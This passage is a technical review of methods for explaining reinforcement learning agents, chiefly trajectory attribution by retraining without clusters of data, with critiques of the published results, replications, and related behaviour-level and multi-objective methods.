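# Explaining reinforcement learning agents through trajectories, memory and subgoals

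## What does it mean to explain a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and reward, without being shown the correct actions. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward. Over many attempts, the agent comes to favour actions that lead to more reward. Engineers have applied the method to games, robotics and many other areas. Training usually produces a neural network, a large set of numbers that converts a description of the situation into an action, without an explanation of why that action was chosen.

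Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply those reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) traces interest in the field to a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and gives a practical motive: people who do not understand an agent have trouble knowing when to step in and when to trust it. Some methods look for reasons in the experience that trained the agent. Others consult a memory, either a log of past attempts or the information the network retains from moment to moment. Still others identify the intermediate goals that an agent sets on the way to its final one.

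### A robot, a goal and a lava cell

Picture a robot on a floor of nine cells, starting at the bottom left.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | | | goal |
| Middle | | lava | |
| Bottom | start | | |

The robot's *state* is the cell it stands in. It has four *actions*, up, down, left and right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the goal earns a *reward* of +1 and ends the attempt, or episode. Falling into the lava earns −1 and also ends the episode. Any other move earns −0.1, so extra moves lower the total reward. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) uses the same three rewards in a larger grid.

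A *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards, such as (start, up, −0.1), (middle left, up, −0.1), (top left, right, −0.1), (top middle, right, +1). Many agents see only part of their situation, for instance through a camera, so their trajectories contain *observations* instead of states.

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, and most algorithms count later rewards for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, sets how much less: a reward that arrives k steps later counts γ to the power k times its face value. Let γ be 0.9. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking that action and then following its policy. For going up from the start, and on to the goal along the top row, the sum is

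Q(start, up) = −0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.81 × (−0.1) + 0.729 × 1 = 0.458.

There is a shorter way to the same number. One cell further on, at middle left, "up" is worth 0.62, so Q(start, up) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next: −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.458. For the best possible policy this relation is the Bellman optimality equation,

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)],

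where s′ is the next state, p its probability, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The sum over next states matters when chance plays a part. If the top middle cell is slippery and one attempt in ten to step right into the goal ends in the lava below, "right" is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 in that cell.

At first the robot knows none of these values. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, it starts from guesses and corrects them after every step:

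Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

with a learning rate α that sets the size of the correction. With all guesses at 0, α at 0.5 and no slipping, the first arrival at the goal lifts the value of "right" in the top middle cell from 0 to 0.5, and the second lifts it to 0.75. Later trajectories carry the gain back, cell by cell, towards the start. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead.

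A robot that learns while driving around the floor learns *online*, from data produced by its own changing policy. In *offline reinforcement learning*, it trains on a fixed set of recorded trajectories without acting in the environment. Deshmukh and colleagues give safety as a reason to train offline, since an agent that explores the real world without knowing enough about it can make catastrophic decisions. Offline learning also makes one kind of explanation easier, because all of the agent's experience is in a searchable file.

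Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision (why did the robot go up just now?), and a global explanation covers the whole policy (how does this robot behave near lava?).

### Faithful and plausible explanations

On this floor the lower route to the goal mirrors the upper one, so going right from the start is also worth 0.458. Suppose the robot learned offline from ten trajectories, all along the upper route, with a cautious algorithm that avoids any action missing from its data. It will go up every time because its data contain only the upper route. An onlooker might think it goes up to keep clear of the lava, but that explanation is wrong because the lower route is exactly as safe.

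Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the output. An explanation can be one without the other. Their paper is about language software, but the same distinction applies to agents.

An explanation can convince people without revealing how a decision was made. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) shows this with the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The study recorded 60 people explaining their moves aloud as they played, then used more than 2,000 pairs of move and explanation to train a network to write first-person reasons for any move. By the paper's definition, these reasons need not reveal how an agent really decides. Another 128 people watched five moves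 and rated the reasons given for them. They rated the generated reasons above randomly chosen ones on every scale, including whether the reasons helped them understand why the agent acted as it did. But the five moves came from human players, so the network had played no part in the choices it justified.

In a second study, Ehsan and colleagues asked 65 people to compare two versions of the network. One version received only the seven-by-seven window of cells around the frog, which is about what a Q-learning agent needs to play well, and the other received the whole board. The whole-board version inspired more confidence in the agent, by 48 to 15. But it could give reasons that draw on the rest of the board, and such reasons cannot be faithful for an agent that plays from the small window. The team acknowledged this trade-off, saying it wanted fast explanations that non-experts could follow,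 and suggested adding other methods where accuracy matters. Milani and colleagues, however, warn that such rationalizations may raise people's trust in an agent without giving them any basis for it.

Asking people whether an explanation is good cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Showing that people do better at a task with the explanation is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to accept, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system works.

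Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. One common test, erasure, removes whatever the explanation lists as important and checks whether the decision changes. If the lava is removed from the floor, the robot above still goes up, since its policy depends only on the cell it stands in, so the onlooker's explanation fails. Such tests rely on assumptions, for instance that the parts of an input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can pass all of them, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which cases. Measuring faithfulness is still an open problem. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, different tests can capture different aspects of faithfulness, and their results can vary across tasks and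 models.

### What Q-values and highlighted inputs leave out

For an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value, that value is about as faithful as a reason can be, but it is useless to most people. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) contrasts two reasons a robot might give its user for going left. One is that the Q-value of "left" is −0.181, and the other is that going left gives a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal. The Q-value could well be the highest available, but a layperson can't tell, and the minus sign suggests a bad move.

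Q-values are in units of reward, which the designer made up, and only comparisons between them carry meaning. On a longer grid with the same rules, a robot nine moves from the goal has a best Q-value of about −0.14 even if it always arrives, because the penalties for eight ordinary moves outweigh the discounted +1. If the designer multiplies every reward by 100, every Q-value is also multiplied by 100, and the robot behaves exactly as before.

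Comparisons can be enough for someone who knows the rules. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026)

 makes the point for small problems: with few states and actions, the paper notes, a user can see why an action is preferable just by looking at the table. The nine-cell floor has seven cells to act from and four actions in each, so 28 numbers describe it completely. An agent that plays from camera images has no such table. Even the small one gives no clue to which trajectories pushed a value up or down, since each correction overwrites the last.

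The other familiar kind of explanation highlights parts of the input. For images, the result is a saliency map, which marks the regions that most affect the decision. One way to make this map is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the agent's output changes, and repeat this across the image. According to *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), early research on explaining these agents concentrated on saliency maps and later turned to training trajectories. Suppose the robot sees the floor through a camera and the map highlights the area around the lava. The user learns that this area affects the choice, but not which past falls taught the robot to avoid it or where the robot is heading now. Experiments have also cast doubt on the conclusions that people draw from saliency maps. Deshmukh and colleagues still consider highlighting useful and present their method, which points to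 past experience, as a complement. Cruz and colleagues instead find that explanations are missing how an action is supposed to help the robot reach its goal.

### Three questions about an agent's behaviour

*Trajectory attribution* explains an agent's decision by identifying the training trajectories whose removal would change it. For the robot that always goes up, these are the ten trajectories along the upper route. Similar methods in ordinary machine learning trace an output to single data points, but *TREX* (2026) observes that an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of experiences, which makes the trajectory the natural unit.

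*What has followed from this action before?* If the robot keeps a log of its episodes, it can look up how often it went up from the middle left cell and how often it then reached the goal. If it succeeded in 38 of 40 tries, it can report a 95% chance of reaching the goal. The log is an *episodic memory*, separate from the policy. Some networks also have an *internal memory*, which is information they carry from one time step to the next. Researchers examine it to find out what an agent retains of the episode so far.

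We can explain some agents by what they are trying to reach next. In these agents, a high-level policy picks a *subgoal*, such as the top left corner, and a low-level policy finds the moves that lead there. Anyone who can see the subgoal knows what the next few moves are for.

The answers are independent of one another. For example, a robot may have a 95% chance of success by the upper route and be aiming for the top left corner, but go that way only because whoever recorded its training data usually did.

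Researchers have not agreed on how to classify methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents. The most recent large attempt, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), classifies more than 250 papers by what they explain and how. A method can explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. Its explanation might be a decision tree that imitates the policy, for example, or a forecast of an action's outcome. The survey counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain actions and only 13 that explain sequences. Saulières suspects that the field inherited this imbalance from research on classifiers, where explanations cover either one decision or the whole model.

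Milani and colleagues had divided the field differently, into explanations of the features that matter for an action, explanations of the learning process and the task (including its rewards), and explanations of long-term behaviour. The same methods fall into quite different categories under the two schemes.

| Kind of explanation | Saulières | Milani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data behind a decision | no branch of its own | learning process and task |
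| Selected clips of behaviour | policy: summary | long-term behaviour |
| Probability of success | action: expected outcomes | learning process and task |
| Internal memory redrawn as a diagram of states | policy: imitation by a simpler model | long-term behaviour |
| Subgoals in a layered agent | policy: hierarchical policy | learning process and task |

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that the categories of Milani and colleagues overlap, since a policy written as a readable program shows both which features matter for an action and what the agent is trying to achieve in the long run. In the newer scheme, the more striking problem is the empty cell in the first row. The closest match for that cell is a handful of works, listed under policy summaries, that identify the states with the greatest effect on training. The newer survey omits the trajectory attribution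 of Deshmukh and colleagues, although that work came out in 2023 and the survey's search for papers ran to 2024.

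## Which past experience led an offline agent to this decision?

The most direct way to learn whether an experience influenced an agent is to retrain the agent without it and see what changes. Deshmukh and colleagues base their version of trajectory attribution on this idea. For each decision they want to explain, they look for the smallest set of trajectories whose removal changes that decision.

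Searching for this set directly is feasible only in tiny problems, because every possible subset of trajectories would need its own training run. The smallest experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues has 60 trajectories, which form 2^60 subsets, more than a billion billion. Removing one trajectory at a time, called *leave-one-out*, takes only 60 runs there but 1,000 in their largest experiment. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes leave-one-out as usually requiring too much computation for reinforcement learning. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore sort the trajectories into about ten clusters and leave out one cluster at a time.

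### From trajectories to explanation policies

To sort trajectories, a computer needs a way to measure how alike two of them are. Deshmukh and colleagues turn each trajectory into an *embedding*, a list of numbers of fixed length, with the help of a sequence model. This is a neural network that reads a series of items in order and outputs a vector for each one. Every time step contributes three items (the observation, the action and the reward), so a trajectory of T steps yields 3T vectors. The embedding t is their average:

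t = (sum of the 3T output vectors) / 3T.

The averaging comes from language processing, where researchers represent a sentence by averaging its word vectors. Trajectories in which the agent behaves similarly should have similar embeddings.

An algorithm called X-means then groups the embeddings. It extends k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and requires the user to choose k. X-means determines the number of clusters automatically. The team examined the clusters and found recognisable behaviours, such as falling into lava in a grid-world or taking long forward strides in a running task.

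For each cluster, the team trains a new agent, called an *explanation policy*, on all the data outside that cluster, keeping the algorithm, initial weights and settings the same. It trains these policies once and can then reuse them to explain any decision.

The aim was to find the *smallest* set of trajectories, so the method also needs a measure of how much each removal alters the data. Deshmukh and colleagues compute one embedding for an entire data set. They add up the embeddings of its trajectories, divide by a constant M, and apply a function called softmax:

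s = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / M

dₖ = exp(sₖ / h) / Σ exp(sⱼ / h)

Here k and j run over the coordinates, and h, the temperature, sets how strongly the largest coordinates stand out. The result, d, is a list of positive numbers that add up to 1, and it does not depend on the order of the trajectories. The team computes d for the full data and again with each cluster removed in turn. It compares each new list with the original using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much weight must move, and how far, to turn one list into the other. The team then rescales these *data distances* so that the largest is 1.

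For example, let s be (1, 0) for the full data and h be 1, so that d is (0.73, 0.27). Removing a cluster that contributed (0.5, 0) changes d to (0.62, 0.38), but removing one that contributed (0.5, 0.5) leaves d unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between coordinates. A cluster with a data distance near zero is therefore not necessarily small, and the measure is only a rough stand-in for the size of the set.

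### The attribution rule

At a given state, the method compares the original agent's action with the action of every explanation policy. It keeps the clusters whose removal changes the action most. Among those, it picks the cluster whose removal changes the data embedding least. With π for the original policy, πⱼ for the policy trained without cluster j, and W for the data distance, the rule is:

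K = the clusters j with the largest distance between π(s) and πⱼ(s)

answer = the cluster j in K with the smallest W(d, dⱼ)

Suppose that at some cell in the grid-world, the policies trained without clusters 2, 4, 6 and 9 choose a different action from the original policy, and the other six don't. Action distance here depends only on whether the action changes, so the four clusters tie for the largest. Their published data distances are 0.0034, 0.0042, 0.0005 and 0.1745. Cluster 6 has the smallest, so the method attributes the decision to it.

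The data distances do not depend on the state. Cluster 6 has the smallest of the ten, so in the grid-world it is chosen whenever removing it changes the action, regardless of what removing the other clusters does. When actions are continuous, as with the torques on a robot's joints, two explanation policies almost never differ from the original by exactly the same amount. K therefore almost always contains a single cluster, and the data distance does not affect the choice.

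A whole cluster is too much to show a person, so the team displays three trajectories from it, chosen only for how well they match the context of the decision. Retraining tested the cluster as a whole, not each trajectory. A displayed trajectory will therefore tend to look relevant even if it had no influence of its own, which makes the explanation more plausible but not more faithful.

### Results in three environments

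The grid-world uses the same rewards as the nine-cell floor. Deshmukh and colleagues recorded 60 trajectories from other agents and used them to train a model-based agent, which first learns from the data how the environment responds to actions. In their main example, the agent goes right in cell (1,1). The method attributed this decision to three trajectories, only one of which passes through that cell. The team concludes that distant experiences can shape a decision. This is possible in principle, since the Bellman equation passes the value of a goal or a fall back along the cells that lead to it.

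Removing a cluster changed the action in 2% to 14% of states. In all ten cases, it also lowered the estimated value of the starting state (the total reward the agent expects from there), from 0.306 for the original policy to between 0.286 and just under 0.306 for the explanation policies. Cluster 6 received half of the attributions, cluster 3 three eighths and cluster 4 one eighth, which suggests that the team attributed only eight decisions. Cluster 9, labelled as falling into lava, received none, although removing it changed as many actions as removing any other cluster. Its data distance was the second largest.

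HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner whose actions are six torques. The team cut 1,000 recorded trajectories into pieces of 25 steps and grouped them into ten clusters. In one example, the method explains a set of torques by pointing to runs in which the cheetah gets up from the floor, which most people can understand more easily than six numbers. Across the ten clusters, the more a cluster's removal changed the torques, the more the action's value differed under the original policy, with a correlation of 0.99.

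In Seaquest, an Atari game, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and surfaces for oxygen. Deshmukh and colleagues cut 717 trajectories into 30-step pieces and grouped them into eight clusters. They explained a move to the left by showing stretches of play in which the submarine turns to face enemies coming from the left. They trained the agent with the Discrete SAC algorithm, then repeated the analysis with Discrete BCQ. The table orders the clusters by data distance.

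| Cluster removed | Data distance | Actions changed (SAC) | Value estimate (SAC; original 86.0) | Share of attributions (SAC) | Share of attributions (BCQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 92.5% | 87.3 | 31% | 32% |
| 7 | 0.31 | 92.5% | 89.2 | 26% | 24% |
| 0 | 0.48 | 92.5% | 50.9 | 11% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 89.9% | 58.2 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.70 | 92.4% | 70.9 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 94.0% | 3.0 | 3% | 8% |
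| 1 | 0.95 | 89.8% | 57.6 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 92.3% | 66.7 | 4% | 1% |

The original policy's value estimate matches or exceeds those of the explanation policies only in the grid-world, although Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that it does so in all three environments. In Seaquest, the policies trained without clusters 5 and 7 have estimates of 87.3 and 89.2, against 86.0 for the original. In HalfCheetah, three of the ten explanation policies have higher estimates than the original, at 133.5, 135.7 and 138.8 against 131.5.

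The exceptions, clusters 5 and 7, are also the two most common attributions. Together they account for 57% of attributions in Seaquest, although the agent's own value estimate is slightly higher without them. This could make sense if the clusters teach bad habits, since the team labels cluster 5 as the submarine bursting after a collision. The higher estimate could equally be an accident of training, because the differences are small and a value estimate is not a score from actual play. Cluster 3 is harder to explain. Without it, the estimate falls from 86 to 3, so the agent seems to depend on that behaviour more than on any other, yet the method attributes just 3% of decisions to it.

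The order of the rows suggests a reason, since attribution shares fall almost steadily as the data distance grows, and that distance is fixed before anyone looks at a decision. If the content of the clusters made no difference, and each had a three-in-ten chance of tying for the largest action distance at each moment, the rule would produce shares of about 32, 22, 16, 11, 8, 5, 4 and 3%, which are close to the published ones. The same pattern appears in the team's additional experiment with Breakout, a brick-breaking game, where the four clusters with the smallest data distances take 86% of the attributions. The shares therefore can't be used as evidence that the individual attributions are meaningful, though this doesn't prove that they are arbitrary.

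It also weakens the comparison of algorithms. Deshmukh and colleagues take the similar shares under SAC and BCQ as a sign that certain behaviours matter however the agent learns. But both analyses use the same data, and therefore the same data distances, so some agreement is expected whatever the algorithm. The published tables also probably contain a copying error, because the proportions of changed actions for the two algorithms are identical to four decimal places in all eight clusters.

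The Seaquest figures also don't match the rule in another way. Removing cluster 5 changes 92.5% of actions, and no cluster has a smaller data distance. If an action counts only as changed or unchanged, the rule should attribute at least 92.5% of decisions to cluster 5, but the reported share is 31%. The description of the method only assumes that some distance between actions exists, so the code may use a finer distance between joystick moves. Alternatively, the attributed decisions may have come from an unusual sample of states.

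### Do people pick the same trajectories?

Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people who fully understood the grid-world to judge the attributions. In one task, participants saw the agent's action in a cell and chose the trajectory that best explained it. In the other, they marked every trajectory they considered relevant. The options included trajectories to which the method had attributed the action, a random one, and one from a different cluster.

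Across three questions, participants chose an attributed trajectory as the best explanation 70% of the time on average. Two of the four options were attributed trajectories, so guessing would give 50%. If all ten participants answered all three questions, 70% is 21 choices out of 30, and guessing would produce at least that many about one time in fifty. This calculation treats the choices as independent, which probably makes the result look stronger than it is, because ten people answered the same three questions. In the other task, an average of nine of the ten participants marked one of the attributed trajectories as relevant, but the other attributed trajectory often did no better than a random one.

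The study measures whether the explanations are plausible, meaning that they match people's intuitions. The team takes the 70% agreement as a sign that human understanding aligns with the factors that really drive the agent. They take the remaining 30% as cases where people failed to identify those factors, and so as evidence that the tool is needed. This interpretation treats both agreement and disagreement as support for the method, so no outcome could have counted against it. It also assumes that the attributions are right, because otherwise there would be no basis for saying that the participants were wrong.

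The paper acknowledges that there was no benchmark for such explanations and no other method to compare with, and it calls for more extensive human studies.

### Two replications

Two teams repeated the work in 2024, and both published their results in Transactions on Machine Learning Research. The original team had released code only for the grid-world, so the replicators had to rebuild the other experiments.

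Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories': A Reproducibility Study*, break the original paper down into four claims. Three of them, they conclude, hold in part:

- Training on fewer trajectories lowers the value estimate of the starting state. The original figures already show why the support is only partial: the claim is true of all ten clusters in the grid-world, six of eight in Seaquest and seven of ten in HalfCheetah.
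- Trajectories in the same cluster share a high-level pattern.
- Distant trajectories influence decisions. The original support for this consisted largely of pictures, and the replication added a numerical measure.

Researchers who repeated the original study with 20 people could not support the remaining claim, that people correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision, because the original study was so limited. They obtained agreement figures of 72.5% and 63%, compared with 70% in the original.

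Their results also somewhat weaken the main grid-world example. At the cell (1,1), where the original agent goes right, all four actions tie after the removal, so the new agent has no preference and its action depends on how the program breaks ties. The missing trajectories did matter, because they gave the original agent its reason to prefer "right". But the "different action" that the rule requires results only from the tie-breaking, and the new agent might have gone right as before if the program broke ties another way.

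Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) are more favourable in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*. They tested the method in the grid-world, Seaquest and HalfCheetah and affirm that it is effective in all three. They also tried another way of clustering and ranked the trajectories within a cluster, which is relevant to the problem that the examples people see are chosen by resemblance alone. In their enlarged human study, people found the explanations harder to interpret in the more complex environments, where explanations would be most useful because anyone can work out a small grid by hand.

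A replication can confirm that a procedure gives similar results when someone else carries it out, but not that the procedure identifies causes, because any flaw in the reasoning will reappear in every faithful repetition. The next three objections concern that reasoning.

### When no removal changes the action

In many states, the agent may do the same thing whichever cluster is missing. The natural answer would then be that no single cluster explains the decision, but the printed rule always selects one. If every action distance is zero, all the clusters tie for the largest and enter K, and the method picks the one with the smallest data distance, even though removing it made no difference to the decision.

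The situation is common even in the grid-world. The proportions of changed actions for the ten clusters add up to 0.82, so in at least 18% of states, no cluster's removal changes the action. The rule would select cluster 6 for all of these states.

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the Seaquest experiment, removing some clusters changed no action at all, yet their table still attributes decisions to those clusters. An easy fix is to have the method return nothing when the largest action distance is zero. For continuous actions, the threshold has to be above zero, since two trained networks rarely output exactly the same torque.

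### Clusters that hide one another

A cluster may have influenced a decision even if removing it changes nothing. In another example, the robot on the nine-cell floor uses the same cautious algorithm but learns from fifteen trajectories in three clusters. Five trajectories follow the upper route straight to the goal. Five take the same route but bump into the top wall once. The last five go right from the starting cell and then up into the lava.

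The trained robot goes up from the start. It still goes up if either the straight runs or the runs with a bump are removed, because the other cluster contains the same action. Removing the lava runs makes no difference either. The robot turns right only when both upper clusters are missing, because the remaining data contain no other action at the start. The two clusters together are the reason it goes up, and a method that removes one cluster at a time will never find that. The printed rule could return the lava runs, depending on the data distances.

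Researchers who assign values to training data know this problem well. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves, for a simplified case, that if every kind of example occurs at least twice in the data, each example has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero, so any ranking of them breaks ties arbitrarily. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates the same effect with a handful of clustered points. Only the point that is alone in its cluster has a nonzero value, because removing any other point does not change the model's decision boundary.

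Removing whole clusters partly avoids the problem of redundant trajectories, because near-copies usually land in the same cluster and are removed together. Leave-one-out would make each copy look dispensable, since the others remain in the data. But clusters group trajectories by similarity of behaviour over their whole length, so two trajectories in different clusters can still teach the same action in a particular state.

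The standard remedy is the *Shapley value*, from game theory. A cluster's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that cluster is added to the data, taken over every possible order of adding the clusters one by one. The robot scores 1 if it goes up from the start and 0 otherwise. Whichever upper cluster is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and each is added before the other in half of the orders. The two upper clusters therefore get ½ each and the lava runs get 0, which matches what actually happened.

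Credit divided in this way still doesn't show whether a cluster was indispensable. A cluster could also get a value of ½ if it is one of two that are both needed, because then whichever is added second gets credit for the whole change. It helps to report which combinations are enough, for example either of these two clusters alone.

Exact Shapley values require more training: 256 combinations of data for the eight Seaquest clusters, compared with eight reduced data sets for the original method. That much training is feasible in a small task. *RL-IF* (2026), which studies agents that learn online, used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of deletions in FrozenLake, a small grid-world with holes in the ice. A compromise would be to remove clusters in pairs, which requires less training because eight clusters form only 28 pairs, and would still detect the robot's case.

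### Would removing random trajectories do the same?

Seaquest has the opposite problem, because removing any cluster makes the retrained agent choose a different action from the original in about 90% of states. The game has 18 possible actions, so two agents that chose actions at random would disagree 94% of the time. In Breakout, which has four actions, random agents would disagree 75% of the time, and the published figures range from 67% to 76%. By this measure, the retrained agents resemble the original hardly more than a random agent does.

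The agents may differ less than that suggests. By the original Seaquest policy's value estimates, the explanation policies' actions differ from its own by 1.6 to 1.9 on average, compared with a value of 86 for the starting state. It seems that for much of the game several moves are about equally good, and a small change in training is enough to swap one for another. This weakens the attribution, because changes unrelated to the content of the missing cluster could have the same effect.

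Training supplies such nudges by itself. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) observes that retraining on identical data will generally produce a different model, because the initial weights and the selection of each batch of examples are random. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the output of a model trained on a data set S as

f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ),

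where F(S) is the average output over many training runs, ξ stands for the random choices of one run, and ε is the noise they cause. An explanation should report how F changes when a cluster is missing. Comparing one original policy with one explanation policy gives the change in F plus the difference between two noise terms, with no way to separate them. The noise can be the larger part. In image classification, *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that it often dominates the estimated influence of training examples.

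Deshmukh and colleagues start all their policies from the same initial weights, but this precaution may not reduce the training noise much. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained image classifiers while separately controlling three sources of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the data and the random alterations made to the images. In short training runs, fixing some of the sources reduced the variation between models. In runs of 32 or more passes through the data, any one source alone produced about as much variation as all three together. Removing a cluster changes which examples the agent sees and in what order, and the Seaquest agents trained until their performance levelled off. If reinforcement learning behaves in the same way, identical initial weights barely reduce the noise.

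Two controls would show how much of the change is due to removing the cluster. One is to retrain on the full data several times with different random seeds. If two such agents disagree in 90% of states, the 92.5% change for cluster 5 is only weak evidence of that cluster's influence. The other is to remove the same number of trajectories at random, which also accounts for the effect of having less data. *TREX*, which applies leave-one-cluster-out to agents with several objectives, similarly acknowledges that if a removal makes the agent worse at every objective, the cause may be poorer training data rather than the cluster's importance. Deshmukh and colleagues report neither control. This is less of a problem for their grid-world results, where a removal changes at most 14% of actions, although ties like the one at (1,1) can still cause accidental changes.

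Methods that don't remove data avoid the noise of retraining, but they address a different question. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate imitator on each behaviour in the data and attributes the agent's action to the imitator whose action is closest. This shows which recorded behaviour the action resembles, but the agent could have learned the action from somewhere else.

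The control with random removal is practical and can give a clear answer. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used it on a language model that learned online. Nautiyal planted a habit with a known cause by giving bonus rewards to some of the model's responses when they contained a nonsense word, then measured the proportion of answers to 20 test prompts that contained the word. Retraining without the rewarded responses lowered this proportion by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs, while retraining without an equally large random set of other responses changed it by 0.000 each time.

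## Can influence be traced more finely, and in agents that are still learning?

A long trajectory can contain several behaviours, and removing clusters of trajectories does not show which part of a trajectory mattered. The method also needs a fixed data set, which an agent that learns online does not have.

### Attributing an action to a behaviour

Rishav and colleagues object that trajectory methods treat each trajectory as a single unit. The objection is only partly fair to Deshmukh and colleagues, who cut their longer recordings into short pieces. But cutting at a fixed length can split a movement such as a leap. Rishav and colleagues instead use the data to choose the boundaries.

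The method first translates each trajectory into a sequence of codes. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, reads the states and actions in order and outputs a vector at each step. The method then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a *codebook*, a learned list of 16 vectors for a grid-world and 128 for harder tasks. A second transformer is trained to predict the following states from the codes, which forces the codes to capture what the agent is doing.

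Small variations can give the same behaviour different codes, so the team then groups the codes. They draw a graph with one node per code and connect codes i and j with the weight

w(i, j) = frequency of the step from i to j + λ × ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖²,

where c is a code's vector and λ sets the balance between the terms. An algorithm called spectral clustering splits the graph where the connections are weakest. Codes that often follow one another end up together, which makes sense because a behaviour usually lasts several steps. The team wants the second term to group codes with similar vectors, but as printed it does the reverse, since the squared distance is largest for the least similar codes. Their program may use a different measure. They also tuned λ to get clusters that people could interpret, and a division that people find natural need not be one that mattered in training.

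The team tested the method on a grid-world with lava and two goals, on HalfCheetah and on Seaquest, using data from partly trained agents. They found 12 behaviours in the grid-world and 10 in each of the other two. Some have informative labels, such as crossing lava, filling up with oxygen, or falling and recovering. Others are uninformative, such as "exploration variety", which is the label for three of the ten Seaquest behaviours.

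For each behaviour, the method trains an imitator on the matching segments. It then attributes an action to the behaviour whose imitator would have acted most similarly. For example, the cheetah might apply torques of 0.5 and 0.1 at two joints, where the "leaping" imitator would have applied 0.4 and 0.1 and the "braking" imitator −0.3 and 0.1. The mean squared differences are 0.005 and 0.32, so the method attributes the action to leaping. For discrete actions, it compares probabilities instead. Resemblance does not show where the agent learned an action. Every imitator must also predict an action in every state, including states unlike any in its own segments, so an imitator trained only on surfacing for oxygen can match a move by chance.

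The preprint supports its attributions with examples. In the journal version, Rishav and colleagues compared the method with trajectory-level baselines in four offline environments and found that it did better on fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence. The fidelity result matters more for explaining what the agent actually learned, because human preference reflects how plausible an explanation seems.

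### Agents with several objectives

Some agents balance several objectives according to a preference that the user sets, such as equal weight for speed and energy saving. *TREX* explains these agents by removing short pieces of behaviour. For each preference, it records 25 episodes of the trained agent, cuts them into overlapping 20-step pieces and clusters them. It then trains a small copy of the agent on all the pieces, and one further copy without each cluster. For objective i, the effect of a cluster is

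ΔRᵢ = (return of full copy − return of copy without the cluster) / return of full copy,

where the return is the total reward for that objective. A positive value means that the copy did worse without the cluster. With a misprint corrected, the cluster's score for two objectives with weights w₁ and w₂ is

score = |w₁ × ΔR₁ − w₂ × ΔR₂|.

The score is high when a removal helps one objective and harms the other.

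The clearest results are for HalfCheetah with equal weights.

| Cluster removed | Speed return | Energy-saving return |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Without cluster 0, the copy gains 34% in speed and loses 15% in energy saving. Recordings of that cluster show small, slow hops, so the result makes sense, although the paper's discussion section states the two effects the wrong way round. The published score for cluster 0 is 0.488, but the formula gives 0.244, because the HalfCheetah scores leave out the weights. The scores for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, include them, so scores from the two environments are not comparable.

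When speed had three quarters of the weight, removing a cluster never changed either return by more than 5% in HalfCheetah or Swimmer. The clusters may have been unimportant or redundant with one another, like the two upper-route clusters on the nine-cell floor.

TREX takes its clusters from the finished agent's behaviour. Removing a cluster therefore shows what a copy must be trained on to act like the agent, which can differ from what the agent learned from. The copies are also imperfect. In Swimmer, with a quarter of the weight on speed, the full copy's speed return is 36% higher than the agent's. No removal in that setting changes the return by more than 28%, so the copying error is larger than any effect reported there.

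### Scoring single records during training

*A Snapshot of Influence* calculates influence in online agents instead of measuring it by retraining. The method applies to *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used online algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, the agent acts with its current policy, stores what happens in a new buffer and updates its network on that buffer.

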